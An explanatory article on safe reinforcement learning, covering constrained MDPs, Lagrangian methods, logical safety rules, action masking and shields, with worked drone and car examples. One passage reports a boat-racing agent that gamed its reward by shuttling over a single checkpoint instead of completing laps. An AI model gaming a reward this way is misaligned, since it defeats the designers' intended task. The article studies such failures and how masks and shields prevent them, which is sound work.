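# Logical safety constraints and probabilistic logic shields in reinforcement learning

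## Reinforcement learning and the problem of unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, driving, finance and the training of language models. Some of the actions an agent tries are harmful. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to prevent this while still letting the agent learn its task. One approach is to state the safety requirements as logical rules and add a component, called a shield, that enforces them.

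### States, actions and returns

An agent repeatedly observes the current *state* of its environment, picks an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, possibly negative) and arrives in a new state. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. A reinforcement learning agent's only feedback is the reward, which may arrive long after the action that earned it. The agent's actions also affect what data it sees next.

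A drone has to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer. This example simplifies one in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*. At the depot the drone has two actions. It can fly through a narrow alley, which takes two moves, but the wind there throws it against a wall with probability 0.05. Or it can fly around the buildings, which takes six moves and carries no risk. The reward is −1 for each move and +10 for a delivery, and a crash ends the flight.

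This is a small *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so if a weak battery made the drone easier to blow off course, the battery level would have to be part of the state.

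The *return* of a flight is the sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 1 for simplicity, a delivery through the alley has a return of 10 − 2 = 8, a crash there has a return of −2, and a delivery by the long route has a return of 10 − 6 = 4. The expected return of the alley is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−2) = 7.5.

A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A drone that chooses its route at the depot by coin toss has an expected return of 5.75, and one that always takes the alley has 7.5. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so with these rewards it favors always taking the alley.

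### Policy gradients and PPO

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's parameters. The *policy gradient* is the direction of change in those parameters that increases the expected return fastest. To estimate it, the agent runs its current policy for a while and works out, for every action it took, how much better or worse things went than the average from that state. This difference is the action's *advantage*. The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The gradient estimate is the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Â over the batch of experience, where Â is the estimated advantage.

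The coin-tossing drone's average return is 5.75. A successful flight through the alley has an advantage of +2.25, a detour −1.75 and a crash −7.75. Because crashes are rare, alley flights still have an average advantage of +1.75, so the update makes the drone more likely to choose the alley.

A policy gradient estimate describes the policy that collected the data, and repeated updates on one batch can change the policy so much that it stops working. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to address this. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, 0.8 to 1.2 in the paper's best setting. A drone that has been taking the alley half the time gains nothing by taking it more than 60 percent of the time until it has collected data from new flights.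 On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. The average without clipping was negative because on one task the trained policy did far worse than a random one.

PPO has become one of the most popular algorithms of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). It limits how fast the policy changes, but not what the actions do to the drone or to anyone below it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) therefore use plain PPO as their "safety-agnostic" baseline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*.

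### Harm during training and after it

The drone learns that the alley is dangerous by crashing in it. A thousand training flights through the alley would destroy about fifty drones. A short trial doesn't help much, because twenty flights in a row pass without a crash 36 percent of the time, leaving the agent with no evidence of danger. Bista notes that a real drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn, and that a medical system cannot test dangerous treatments at random. Training in a simulator avoids real crashes, but what the agent learns is only as good as the simulator's match to the real world.

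An agent that behaves safely at the end of training may have acted unsafely while learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which agents trained with PPO had to deliver a package in a grid world while a second aircraft got in their way. The agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it accumulated safety violations during training, while the shielded agent had none.

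A policy can also be unsafe after training. A stochastic policy usually gives a small probability to bad actions, and a neural network may meet states unlike any it trained on. A policy can also be dangerous because it is good at maximising reward. In a second demonstration in the same article, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5 percent. The unshielded agent lost reward for every collision but still settled on the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings.

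### Penalties, cost limits and rules

That outcome is easy to reproduce with the parcel drone. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty K for each crash, and let p be the probability of crashing in the alley. The alley's expected return is now 8 − (10 + K)p, and the detour's is still 4. The alley wins whenever

p < 4 / (10 + K).

With a penalty of 50, five times the reward for a delivery, the drone accepts any crash probability below 6.7 percent, so it keeps flying through an alley where the probability is 5 percent. It takes the detour only if the penalty exceeds 70. Even with a penalty of 390, the drone will take an alley with a crash probability just under 1 percent. No finite penalty reduces the acceptable risk to zero, and a large enough saving in time will outweigh whatever penalty is set.

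Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this kind of calculation for published reward functions. Under the most risk-averse one they tested, a driving policy would be acceptable even if it crashed 2000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Raising the penalty can also fail, because the car can learn not to move. Similarly, if the detour closes and the parcel drone can wait at the depot for a return of 0, it never takes off once the penalty exceeds 150.

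There may be a good penalty weight between too small and too large, but it differs from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a sweep of eight fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1000 in five simulated environments. Agents kept more than three quarters of their unpenalised return at weights up to 1 in one environment, up to 10 in two and up to 30 in the other two. Penalties are still attractive because they need no model of the environment and work with any learning algorithm, but they do not let the designer state how much harm is acceptable.

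A *constrained Markov decision process* takes harm out of the reward and counts it separately, as a cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's goal as maximising its expected return while keeping its expected total cost J_c(π) at or below a limit d. If each crash costs 1 and d is 0.02, the drone may crash on average at most twice per hundred flights, and the designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty for crashing to put in the reward. The drone's best policy is then to take the alley with probability 0.4, which gives an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and an expected return of 5.4. Optimal policies for such problems often have to randomise in this way to meet the limit exactly.

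The usual tools for finding these policies are *Lagrangian methods*, which dominate safe reinforcement learning without a model of the environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). They bring the penalty back but adjust it automatically. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round the multiplier λ changes by the rule

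λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d),

where α is a step size and λ never drops below zero. Too much cost raises the price of harm, and slack under the limit lowers it. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with this addition.

In the parcel drone example, the right value of λ is 70, where the two routes tie. Below 70, the drone does best by always taking the alley, which breaks the limit and raises λ. Above 70, it does best by never taking the alley, which leaves slack and lowers λ. A drone that always switched to the better route would therefore swing between the two and never settle at 40 percent. Neural policies change more gradually, but they also oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced constraint violations during training to such oscillation and overshoot, and damped them with techniques from control engineering. This did not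 fully solve the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports up to 74 percent fewer violations in simulation.

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, however well the method is tuned. The drone that enters the alley on 40 percent of its flights still runs the full 5 percent risk on each of those flights. On a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a Lagrangian method had a mean safety cost of 16.65 per episode, but the cost was 51 or more in the worst tenth of episodes and about 64 or more in the worst hundredth. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state and aims to keep every episode within that budget. Its mean cost was 0.22, and its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for the Lagrangian method.

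The strictest constraint is a rule that must hold at every step with probability 1. Some kinds of harm require such a rule. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors can be irreversibly damaged if the torque exceeds its limit even once. For the drone, such a rule might forbid the alley outright. The drone would then never crash, but its return would be 4 instead of the 5.4 that the cost limit allowed. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note that more safety usually means less reward. They also find that the choice of formulation is related to when safety begins. Algorithms that limit a cumulative cost are mostly designed to be safe once training has converged, and the survey lists no theoretical safety guarantee for PPO-Lagrangian. Algorithms designed to be safe during training as well typically enforce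 a condition at each step.

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment can avoid its first unsafe action only by luck. A safety rule that holds from the start of training must therefore come from outside the agent's own experience, for instance from a model of the dynamics, a known set of safe states or an expert. Logic is one way to write such knowledge down.

### The logic behind the rules

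Propositional logic is built from *atoms*, statements that are either true or false. Suppose the drone has a wind sensor and the alley is dangerous only in a crosswind. This situation needs only two atoms, *crosswind* (there is a crosswind) and *alley* (the drone flies into the alley). Yang and colleagues write atoms with a property and an argument, as in obstc(front) for "there is an obstacle in front". A *literal* is an atom or its negation.

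Connectives build larger formulas out of atoms. The negation ¬A is true when A is false. The conjunction A ∧ B ("and") is true when both parts are true, and the disjunction A ∨ B ("or") when at least one is. The implication A → B ("if A, then B") is false in one case only, when A is true and B is false. A *truth assignment* fixes each atom as true or false, and thereby settles the truth of every formula made from those atoms. Two atoms allow four assignments and n atoms allow 2ⁿ. The drone's rule is crosswind → ¬alley, "if there is a crosswind, do not fly into the alley":

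| crosswind | alley | ¬alley | crosswind → ¬alley |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | **false** |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true |

Only the first row breaks the rule. The last two rows have no crosswind, so the rule holds whatever the drone does, and the drone may take the short way. The formula ¬(crosswind ∧ alley) is true in exactly the rows where the rule holds, so it expresses the same rule.

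A *shield* is a component between the agent and its environment that checks the agent's options against safety rules at every step and changes the agent's behaviour where necessary. Blocking shields sort actions into allowed and forbidden ones, while reweighting shields, such as the probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues, shift probability from riskier actions to safer ones.

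## Safety rules written as logic over state attributes

The drone's rule, crosswind → ¬alley, depends on only two facts, and not on others such as the battery level or the parcel's weight. To use such a rule, a designer needs a way to link the MDP's states to the formula's atoms and to turn the formula into a list of actions the agent may take.

### From states to unsafe states

A *state attribute* is a feature of the state that is either true or false. A *labelling function* L maps each state s to the set L(s) of attributes that are true in it. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, write this as L: S → 2^AP, where AP is the set of attributes and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. One of their test environments is a slippery 20-by-20 grid with labels such as "target" and "unsafe", so the single rule "never be in an unsafe cell"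 covers all 400 cells.

A *state constraint* is a propositional formula φ over the attributes. The unsafe states are those whose attributes make φ false:

S_unsafe = { s : L(s) does not satisfy φ }.

For example, three attributes describe a self-driving car at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light: *red* (the car's light is red), *pedestrian* (someone is on the crossing) and *car* (the car is on the crossing). The state constraint is ¬(pedestrian ∧ car), which means that the car and a pedestrian are never on the crossing together.

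| red | pedestrian | car | ¬(pedestrian ∧ car) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | **false** |
| true | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

Every state with the labels of the first or fifth row is unsafe, whatever the car's speed or the time of day. Two states with the same labels are always classified the same way, so if no attribute records whether the road is wet, no formula can distinguish wet roads from dry ones.

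### From unsafe states to allowed actions

Traffic law also forbids driving onto the crossing at a red light. The state constraint ¬(red ∧ car) would not express this correctly. A car that entered on green and is still on the crossing when the light changes would break it, although all that car has to do is drive off. The law concerns a change from one state to the next, so the formula has to mention both. A *transition constraint* is a formula over the current attributes, the action and the next attributes. With a prime for "at the next step", the red-light rule is

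(red ∧ ¬car) → ¬car′.

Let ψ be the conjunction of this rule and ¬(pedestrian′ ∧ car′), the state constraint applied to the next state. The *allowed set* in state s contains the actions whose possible successors all satisfy ψ:

A_ψ(s) = { a : (L(s), a, L(s′)) satisfies ψ for every s′ with T(s, a, s′) > 0 }.

Suppose the car can *wait*, *drive* (from the stop line onto the crossing, or off the crossing), or *turn* into a side street from the stop line. The light can change at any time step. A pedestrian on the crossing may need more than one time step to clear it, and new pedestrians enter only while the car's light is red.

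Now the car is at the line, the light is green and a slow pedestrian is still on the crossing. If the car waits or turns, it is off the crossing at the next step, and both rules hold whatever the light and the pedestrian do. If it drives, there are two kinds of successor. Either the pedestrian has left and ψ holds, or the pedestrian is still there and ψ fails. One failure is enough to remove the action, so the allowed set is {wait, turn}. The same check gives the allowed actions in other situations:

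| Situation | True attributes | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| At the line, red light, nobody crossing | red | wait, turn |
| At the line, green light, pedestrian still crossing | pedestrian | wait, turn |
| At the line, green light, nobody crossing | none | wait, drive, turn |
| On the crossing, light has turned red | red, car | drive |

In the last row waiting is forbidden, because a pedestrian may step out in front of the stationary car.

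The size of the probabilities doesn't affect this test. Driving is forbidden in the second row even if the pedestrian has a 99 percent chance of clearing the crossing in time. If the model included a one-in-a-million chance of a pedestrian stepping out on green, driving would be forbidden in the third row too, and the car would never cross. The test also covers only one step ahead, so it can allow a car to go too fast to stop, which is a problem for the shields in the next section.

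*Action masking* is the simplest way to enforce the allowed set once it is known. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a method that prevents the agent from outputting a forbidden action. A mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the car's policy gives 0.6 to drive, 0.3 to wait and 0.1 to turn, and a pedestrian on the crossing makes driving forbidden, the mask changes these probabilities to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, list two alternatives: replacing an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent has chosen, and projecting it onto the set of safe actions.

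Traffic lights are a good case for a mask because the controller sets the next signal phase, so each action has one known outcome and is easy to check. In *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent chooses the next phase for a junction. A graph records which phases may follow each phase, and the mask leaves only the legal successors of the current phase available. This mask replaces the separate safety layer that checked the agent's choices in the same team's earlier controller.

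Instead of checking successor states, designers can write a *precondition* for each action, a formula over the current attributes alone. For the car, the precondition of driving is car ∨ (¬red ∧ ¬pedestrian). This formula agrees with the table and needs no transition model while the car is running. But the designer has to work out the consequences of driving beforehand, and the formula becomes wrong without warning if pedestrians start stepping out on green.

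### Rules with variables

One rule with a variable can cover every crossing in a city: for every crossing x, pedestrian(x) → ¬enter(x). This rule is not propositional, because pedestrian(x) has no truth value until x stands for a particular crossing. *Grounding* replaces the variable with each object in turn, so three crossings give three propositional rules, and the allowed set follows from them as before. The number of copies grows quickly when a rule has several variables. For example, a rule about pairs of cars has 400 copies for 20 cars, counting each car paired with itself.

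Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fill in Sudoku boards where a number may not appear twice in a row or column. On a 5 by 5 board, this one rule becomes 125 preconditions, one for each combination of number and cell, and each precondition mentions the eight other cells in the same row and column. But their agent can learn a lot from one mistake. After training on a single forbidden move, it lowered the probability of four related moves. PPO-Lagrangian, which received only a penalty for the same mistake, lowered the probability of that one move.

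An earlier system used grounded rules to save time rather than to prevent harm. In *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks*, Kimura, Chaudhury and colleagues (2021) had an agent look for a coin in a text game with connected rooms. A parser turned sentences such as "There is an unguarded exit to the west" into attributes. One rule, repeated for the four directions, barred the agent from entering a room without a coin unless it had visited all the connected rooms. The rules were encoded in a logical neural network, which gives each statement a lower and an upper bound on its truth. If the agent proposed going west when the rules implied it should not, the lower bound rose above the upper one, and the shield made the agent choose again.

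The shielded agent learned faster than the one without rules. A variant with added positive advice, such as "if you have found the west room, go west", learned faster still. Positive rules cannot serve as hard constraints, because an agent that sees exits to the east and the west would have to go both ways at once and would have no allowed action. Kimura and colleagues' variant could use them because it turned them into weights on the agent's choices.

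### Rules about the past

Some rules depend on history. Take "never enter before the light has been green", for a light that can also flash amber. If it is flashing amber now, the current attributes do not reveal whether it was green earlier, so no formula over them can express the rule. The remedy is to add an attribute *seen_green* that serves as a memory. It starts out false, and after each step its new value is

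seen_green′ = seen_green ∨ green′.

The rule is now enter → seen_green, which is an ordinary propositional formula, so the definition of the allowed set does not change. The agent also needs the new attribute, because otherwise the rule would allow different actions in two states that look identical to the agent.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), the usual language for such rules, adds operators for time to propositional logic, including □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually"), ○ ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The task in Hasanbeig and colleagues' grid is ◇target ∧ □¬unsafe, "eventually reach the target and never enter an unsafe cell". Only the second half is a safety rule. As Alechina and Logan explain, an agent that breaks a safety rule does so within finitely many steps, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. The first half doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that has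 not yet reached its target may still do so.

Software can translate a safety rule into an *automaton*, a small state machine that reads the attributes at each step and tracks progress through the rule. For the amber light, the automaton has three states: green not yet seen, green seen, and rule broken. The environment state and automaton state together contain all the information needed to check the rule, so the process over these pairs is again an MDP. In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022), a supervisor uses such an automaton to disable every controllable action that would move the automaton into the "rule broken" state.

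*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) gives each action its own precondition, written in a logic that refers only to the present and the past. The logic's main operators are "yesterday" (at the previous step) and "since". Evaluating a formula requires only the current attributes and the truth values of the formula's parts one step earlier, so the memory stays the same size however long the agent runs. The number of added features grows only linearly with the formula's length.

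One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To protect the valve, the agent must leave it in each position for at least three seconds. The precondition for opening is

level ≤ 93 ∧ (closed → closed one step ago ∧ closed two steps ago),

and the one for closing requires a level of at least 4 litres and a valve that has been open equally long. The limits come from looking three seconds ahead. The valve can add at most 6 litres in that time, which takes the tank from 93 to 99, and the outflow can remove at most 3, which leaves 1.

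Preconditions like these are easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose the agent has to choose between "open" and "closed" every second. If it opens the valve at 93 litres, the level may be 95 a second later. The first precondition then rules out "open" and the second still rules out "closed", so the agent has no action left. The limit for "open" should be 97 litres when the valve is already open. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent trained with a mask can still learn the best policy that obeys the rules, but they assume that at least one action is always available.

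Their masks can also compensate for a badly designed reward. In a boat-racing game, the boat is supposed to sail clockwise laps and earns points for arriving at checkpoints from the right direction. An agent without a mask learned to go back and forth over one checkpoint and scored 0 for progress around the track. The mask let the boat move west only if it had last passed the southern or eastern checkpoint, with similar rules for the other directions. The masked agent scored the maximum of 100.

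A memory of yes-or-no attributes is less convenient when rules involve distances and deadlines. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses signal temporal logic, which can express "reach the charging station within 60 seconds" even when the station is on a moving vehicle. The method tracks how much time the agent has to spare in the worst case. Suppose a drone is 100 metres from the charger, flies at up to 5 metres a second and may face a headwind of 1 metre a second. The charger can move away at 1 metre a second, so after 60 seconds it could be 160 metres from the drone's current position. At a guaranteed speed of 4 metres a second, the drone needs 40 seconds to cover that distance and has 20 to spare. The agent can pursue its own task while there is time to spare, and the method corrects its steering in time to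 meet the deadline. It does this from the first training episode, even though the reward does not depend on reaching the charger.

### Logic as a reward

Other methods use the same formulas to produce rewards or costs. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), an earlier paper by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, translates an LTL formula into an automaton and rewards the agent for the automaton's progress. In environments with finitely many states, the agent eventually learns a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns violations of each rule into a separate cost and includes these costs in PPO's training.

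*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes its name from the devices that restrict droids in *Star Wars*. In one of its examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It should give each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and serve no alcohol to minors, but it cannot perceive a guest's age or remember who has been served. A separate component, the bolt, has sensors for these facts and runs the automaton for the rules. It passes the automaton's state to the robot and gives extra reward when the rules are satisfied. The robot can then learn the best policy for the two rewards combined without perceiving the guests' ages.

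The best policy for the combined reward may still break the rules if the penalty is too small, just as the parcel drone accepted crashes. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the bolt's rewards need suitable scaling but don't address how to choose the scale. Even with a good scale, the robot has to break the rules in training to learn the penalties. Varricchione and colleagues tested a bolt and a mask on the party task, in ten runs of 4,000 training episodes each. The agent with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. The agent with the mask could not break them, and it also learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner. A reward can still encourage the robot to serve a first drink, whereas a mask can only stop it from serving a second.

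### What the rules presuppose

A set of allowed actions is reliable only if the attributes and transition model used to compute it are accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) notes that many logic-based methods assume noise-free attribute detectors, which can be hard to obtain in practice. If a camera misses a pedestrian, for example, the allowed set can wrongly include "drive".

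Han and colleagues let the agent learn the labelling function during training. In one version of their Sudoku task, the agent sees the board only as an image of handwritten digits. It receives no labels for the digits, only a signal when a move has broken a rule. A neural network learns from these signals how probable each reading of the board is, and the mask treats the most probable reading as certain. On 5 by 5 boards, 2.5 percent of training episodes contained a violation, compared with 100 percent for plain PPO and 53.7 percent for the probabilistic method of Yang and colleagues. The agent has to make some forbidden moves before its mask becomes reliable, which is harmless in Sudoku but could be dangerous in driving.

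Knowing what actions lead to is just as necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, says the main downside of its approach is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of when an action is unsafe. *System III* (2023) learns to predict the next state and checks the constraints on the prediction, so prediction errors can make the check wrong. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing shields for assuming that a fixed model of the environment is correct. Its method repairs the specification when the environment changes and then computes a new shield.

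In the slippery grid, Hasanbeig and colleagues' cautious agent started with a model in which every move succeeded, although 15 percent of moves actually sent it to a random neighbouring cell. It could see the labels of cells up to two steps away. For each action, it estimated the highest probability of reaching an unsafe cell within a few steps, and it excluded actions for which this probability reached a set threshold. In cells it had rarely visited, it looked further ahead and considered only the actions with the lowest estimated risk. As it counted where its moves led, it updated the model and allowed itself more actions.

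The robot never entered an unsafe cell in 500 training episodes, whereas 36.48 percent of episodes ended in one without these precautions. It also finished learning sooner, after 170 episodes instead of 500. In the video game Pacman, where ghosts chase the player and sometimes move at random, the precautions reduced the share of games in which the agent was caught from 52.69 to 10.77 percent. Some failures remained because a threshold on estimated risk is a weaker requirement than a rule that every possible next state must satisfy.

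## Shields that block actions leading to unsafe states

An action can lead to a state that obeys every rule and still make a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car drives in a straight line toward a wall. The car is in cell x, and its speed v is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. The wall is in cell 5, so the rule is x ≤ 4. At each step the car can *accelerate*, *hold* its speed or *brake*, which changes v by +1, 0 or −1 but never takes it above 2 or below 0. The car then moves forward by its new speed.

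The state (4, 2), with the car in cell 4 at speed 2, obeys the rule x ≤ 4. But the car's only options are to hold its speed and go through the wall to cell 6, or to brake and still reach cell 5. The last chance to prevent the crash is one step earlier, at (2, 1), where the car can accelerate to speed 2 and move to cell 4. A test of the next state alone allows this action because (4, 2) obeys the rule, but a shield must block it to keep the car from hitting the wall.

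The 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, calls a state *dangerous* if the environment can drive the agent from there into an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Position alone rarely determines whether a state is dangerous. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but not at high speed.

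### Finding the states to avoid

A short algorithm finds all the dangerous states. It starts with every state that obeys the rule and repeatedly removes the states that offer no way to stay inside the set:

W₀ = { s : s obeys the rule }

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : some action has all its possible successors in Wᵢ }

The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing, which must happen because there are finitely many states. In each state of the final set W, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible successors all lie in W.

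For the car, W₀ has 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three speeds. The first round removes only (4, 2). The state (3, 2) stays because braking there leads to (4, 1), where the car can brake again and stop in front of the wall. In the second round, accelerating at (2, 1) and holding at (2, 2) both lead to the removed state. Both states have other actions, so they stay, and the algorithm stops with 14 states.

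| State (x, v) | Actions whose next state obeys the rule | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | accelerate, hold, brake | accelerate, hold, brake |
| (2, 1) | accelerate, hold, brake | hold, brake |
| (2, 2) | hold, brake | brake |
| (3, 2) | brake | brake |
| (4, 1) | brake | brake |
| (4, 2) | none | none (removed) |

A faster car needs more rounds, each of which traces the danger one step further back. With a top speed of 3, the first round removes (4, 2), (4, 3) and (3, 3). The second removes (2, 3), because braking there leads to (4, 2), which the first round removed.

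The search can also run in the opposite direction, starting with the states that break the rule and repeatedly adding states in which every action may lead to a state already collected. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains that an opponent can force a violation within i steps from any state collected within i rounds. The states that are never collected form W. This set is a *greatest fixed point*, the largest set that another round of the algorithm would leave unchanged. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) recalls a standard algorithm that computes W in linear time.

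### The environment as an opponent

So far, each of the car's actions has had one outcome. Now suppose the road is icy, so the car may slide one cell further than its speed whenever it moves. The algorithm handles this unchanged because it requires *all* possible successors of an action to be in the set. Braking at (3, 2) now leads either to cell 4 or into the wall, so the first round removes (3, 2) along with (4, 2). The shield also has to block accelerating at (0, 1). This would normally take the car to (2, 2), where it can still stop in time, but a slide would take it to (3, 2).

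This is a *safety game*. The agent picks an action, an opponent called the environment picks one of its possible outcomes, and the agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. The set W is the game's *winning region*.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought this game to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They built it from two automata, one that tracks the safety rule and another, called an *abstraction*, that is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. Each state of the game is a pair of automaton states. The agent wins the game if the real environment does something that the abstraction excludes, so the shield's guarantee covers only environments that behave as modelled.

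For the hot-water tank that Varricchione and colleagues later used, the game has 602 states. Solving it gives the limits on the water level, so no one has to derive them by hand. In some low-water states, the shield also blocks closing the valve because the level might fall, even though it might hold steady. Unlike handwritten preconditions, which can leave the agent with no permitted action, the shield always permits at least one, because the winning region excludes states without one.

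Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. Computing a shield took at most about two seconds in the settings where they report the time.

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order. It had to avoid walls, a moving opponent in one grid, and staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps in the other. Only the agents without a shield received negative rewards for breaking the rules. In the grid with bombs, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations never reached the top score that a shielded agent reached.
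- A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. With the shield the car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. It must not surface while it has enough oxygen and has not yet picked up any divers. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's score about the same.
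- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The shields had accurate inputs in these experiments. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the oxygen level and the submarine's depth directly from the simulator. The grid-world shields used a precise model of the environment. The results therefore show how well shields work when accurate state information or an accurate model is already available.

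### Correctness and minimal interference

A shield is *correct* if the agent never breaks the rule while the shield is active and always has at least one action available. It is *minimally interfering* if it blocks an action only when allowing that action would make it impossible to guarantee the rule. A shield that kept the car parked forever would be correct, but it would interfere more than necessary. The shield built from W has both properties if the model is right and the agent starts in W.

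The shield's correctness can be proved by induction over time. The agent starts in W. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, because the algorithm would otherwise have removed that state. Every possible outcome of an allowed action is also in W, so the agent remains in W after every step. Since every state in W obeys the rule, the agent never breaks it. This holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, whether it uses a trained network, uses an untrained one or chooses at random.

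To see that the shield interferes minimally, consider an action it blocks. At least one possible outcome of that action is a state outside W, which either already breaks the rule or was removed by the algorithm. The algorithm removes a state when every action available there could lead to a state that breaks the rule or was removed in an earlier round. Whatever the agent does, the environment can therefore steer it from one removed state to an earlier-removed one until the rule is broken. Any shield that allowed the original action would have to rely on the environment not doing this.

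*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that a shield of this kind therefore never blocks an agent that already satisfies the rule with certainty. In the original proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, however, "minimal" means that the shield interferes least among the shields that work in *every* environment the abstraction covers. On a dry road, the shield computed for ice would still block accelerating at (0, 1), although a shield computed for a dry road would allow it. A cruder model covers more environments, so the shield computed from it blocks more actions.

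A shield that interferes as little as possible can also make the driving rough. It does nothing while the car speeds toward the wall at speed 2, and then at (3, 2) it allows only braking. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shields that wait until the agent is about to take an unsafe action can degrade its performance by forcing it into safe but suboptimal behaviour. That paper tries to improve how the shield chooses replacement actions. Cano and colleagues instead add rules, such as limits on acceleration and on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. In their simulations, a shield with more of these limits kept the vehicle away from high speeds and sharp turns, but the vehicle took longer to finish.

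### Offering a list or correcting a choice

An action mask is a kind of *pre-shield*, which gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is not allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shields. Both require computing the same sets of allowed actions. Cano and colleagues show that these sets can serve directly as a pre-shield, and that a post-shield can use them to check the agent's action and choose a replacement.

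The two can produce different behaviour from the same policy. Suppose the car is at (2, 1), where the shield blocks accelerating, and its policy gives 0.7 to accelerating, 0.2 to holding and 0.1 to braking. A mask rescales the last two probabilities. A post-shield has to put the 0.7 somewhere, and the result depends on its replacement rule:

| | accelerate | hold | brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
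| Pre-shield (mask) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Post-shield that always substitutes braking | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Post-shield that picks a random allowed action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-shield that takes the agent's next preference | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

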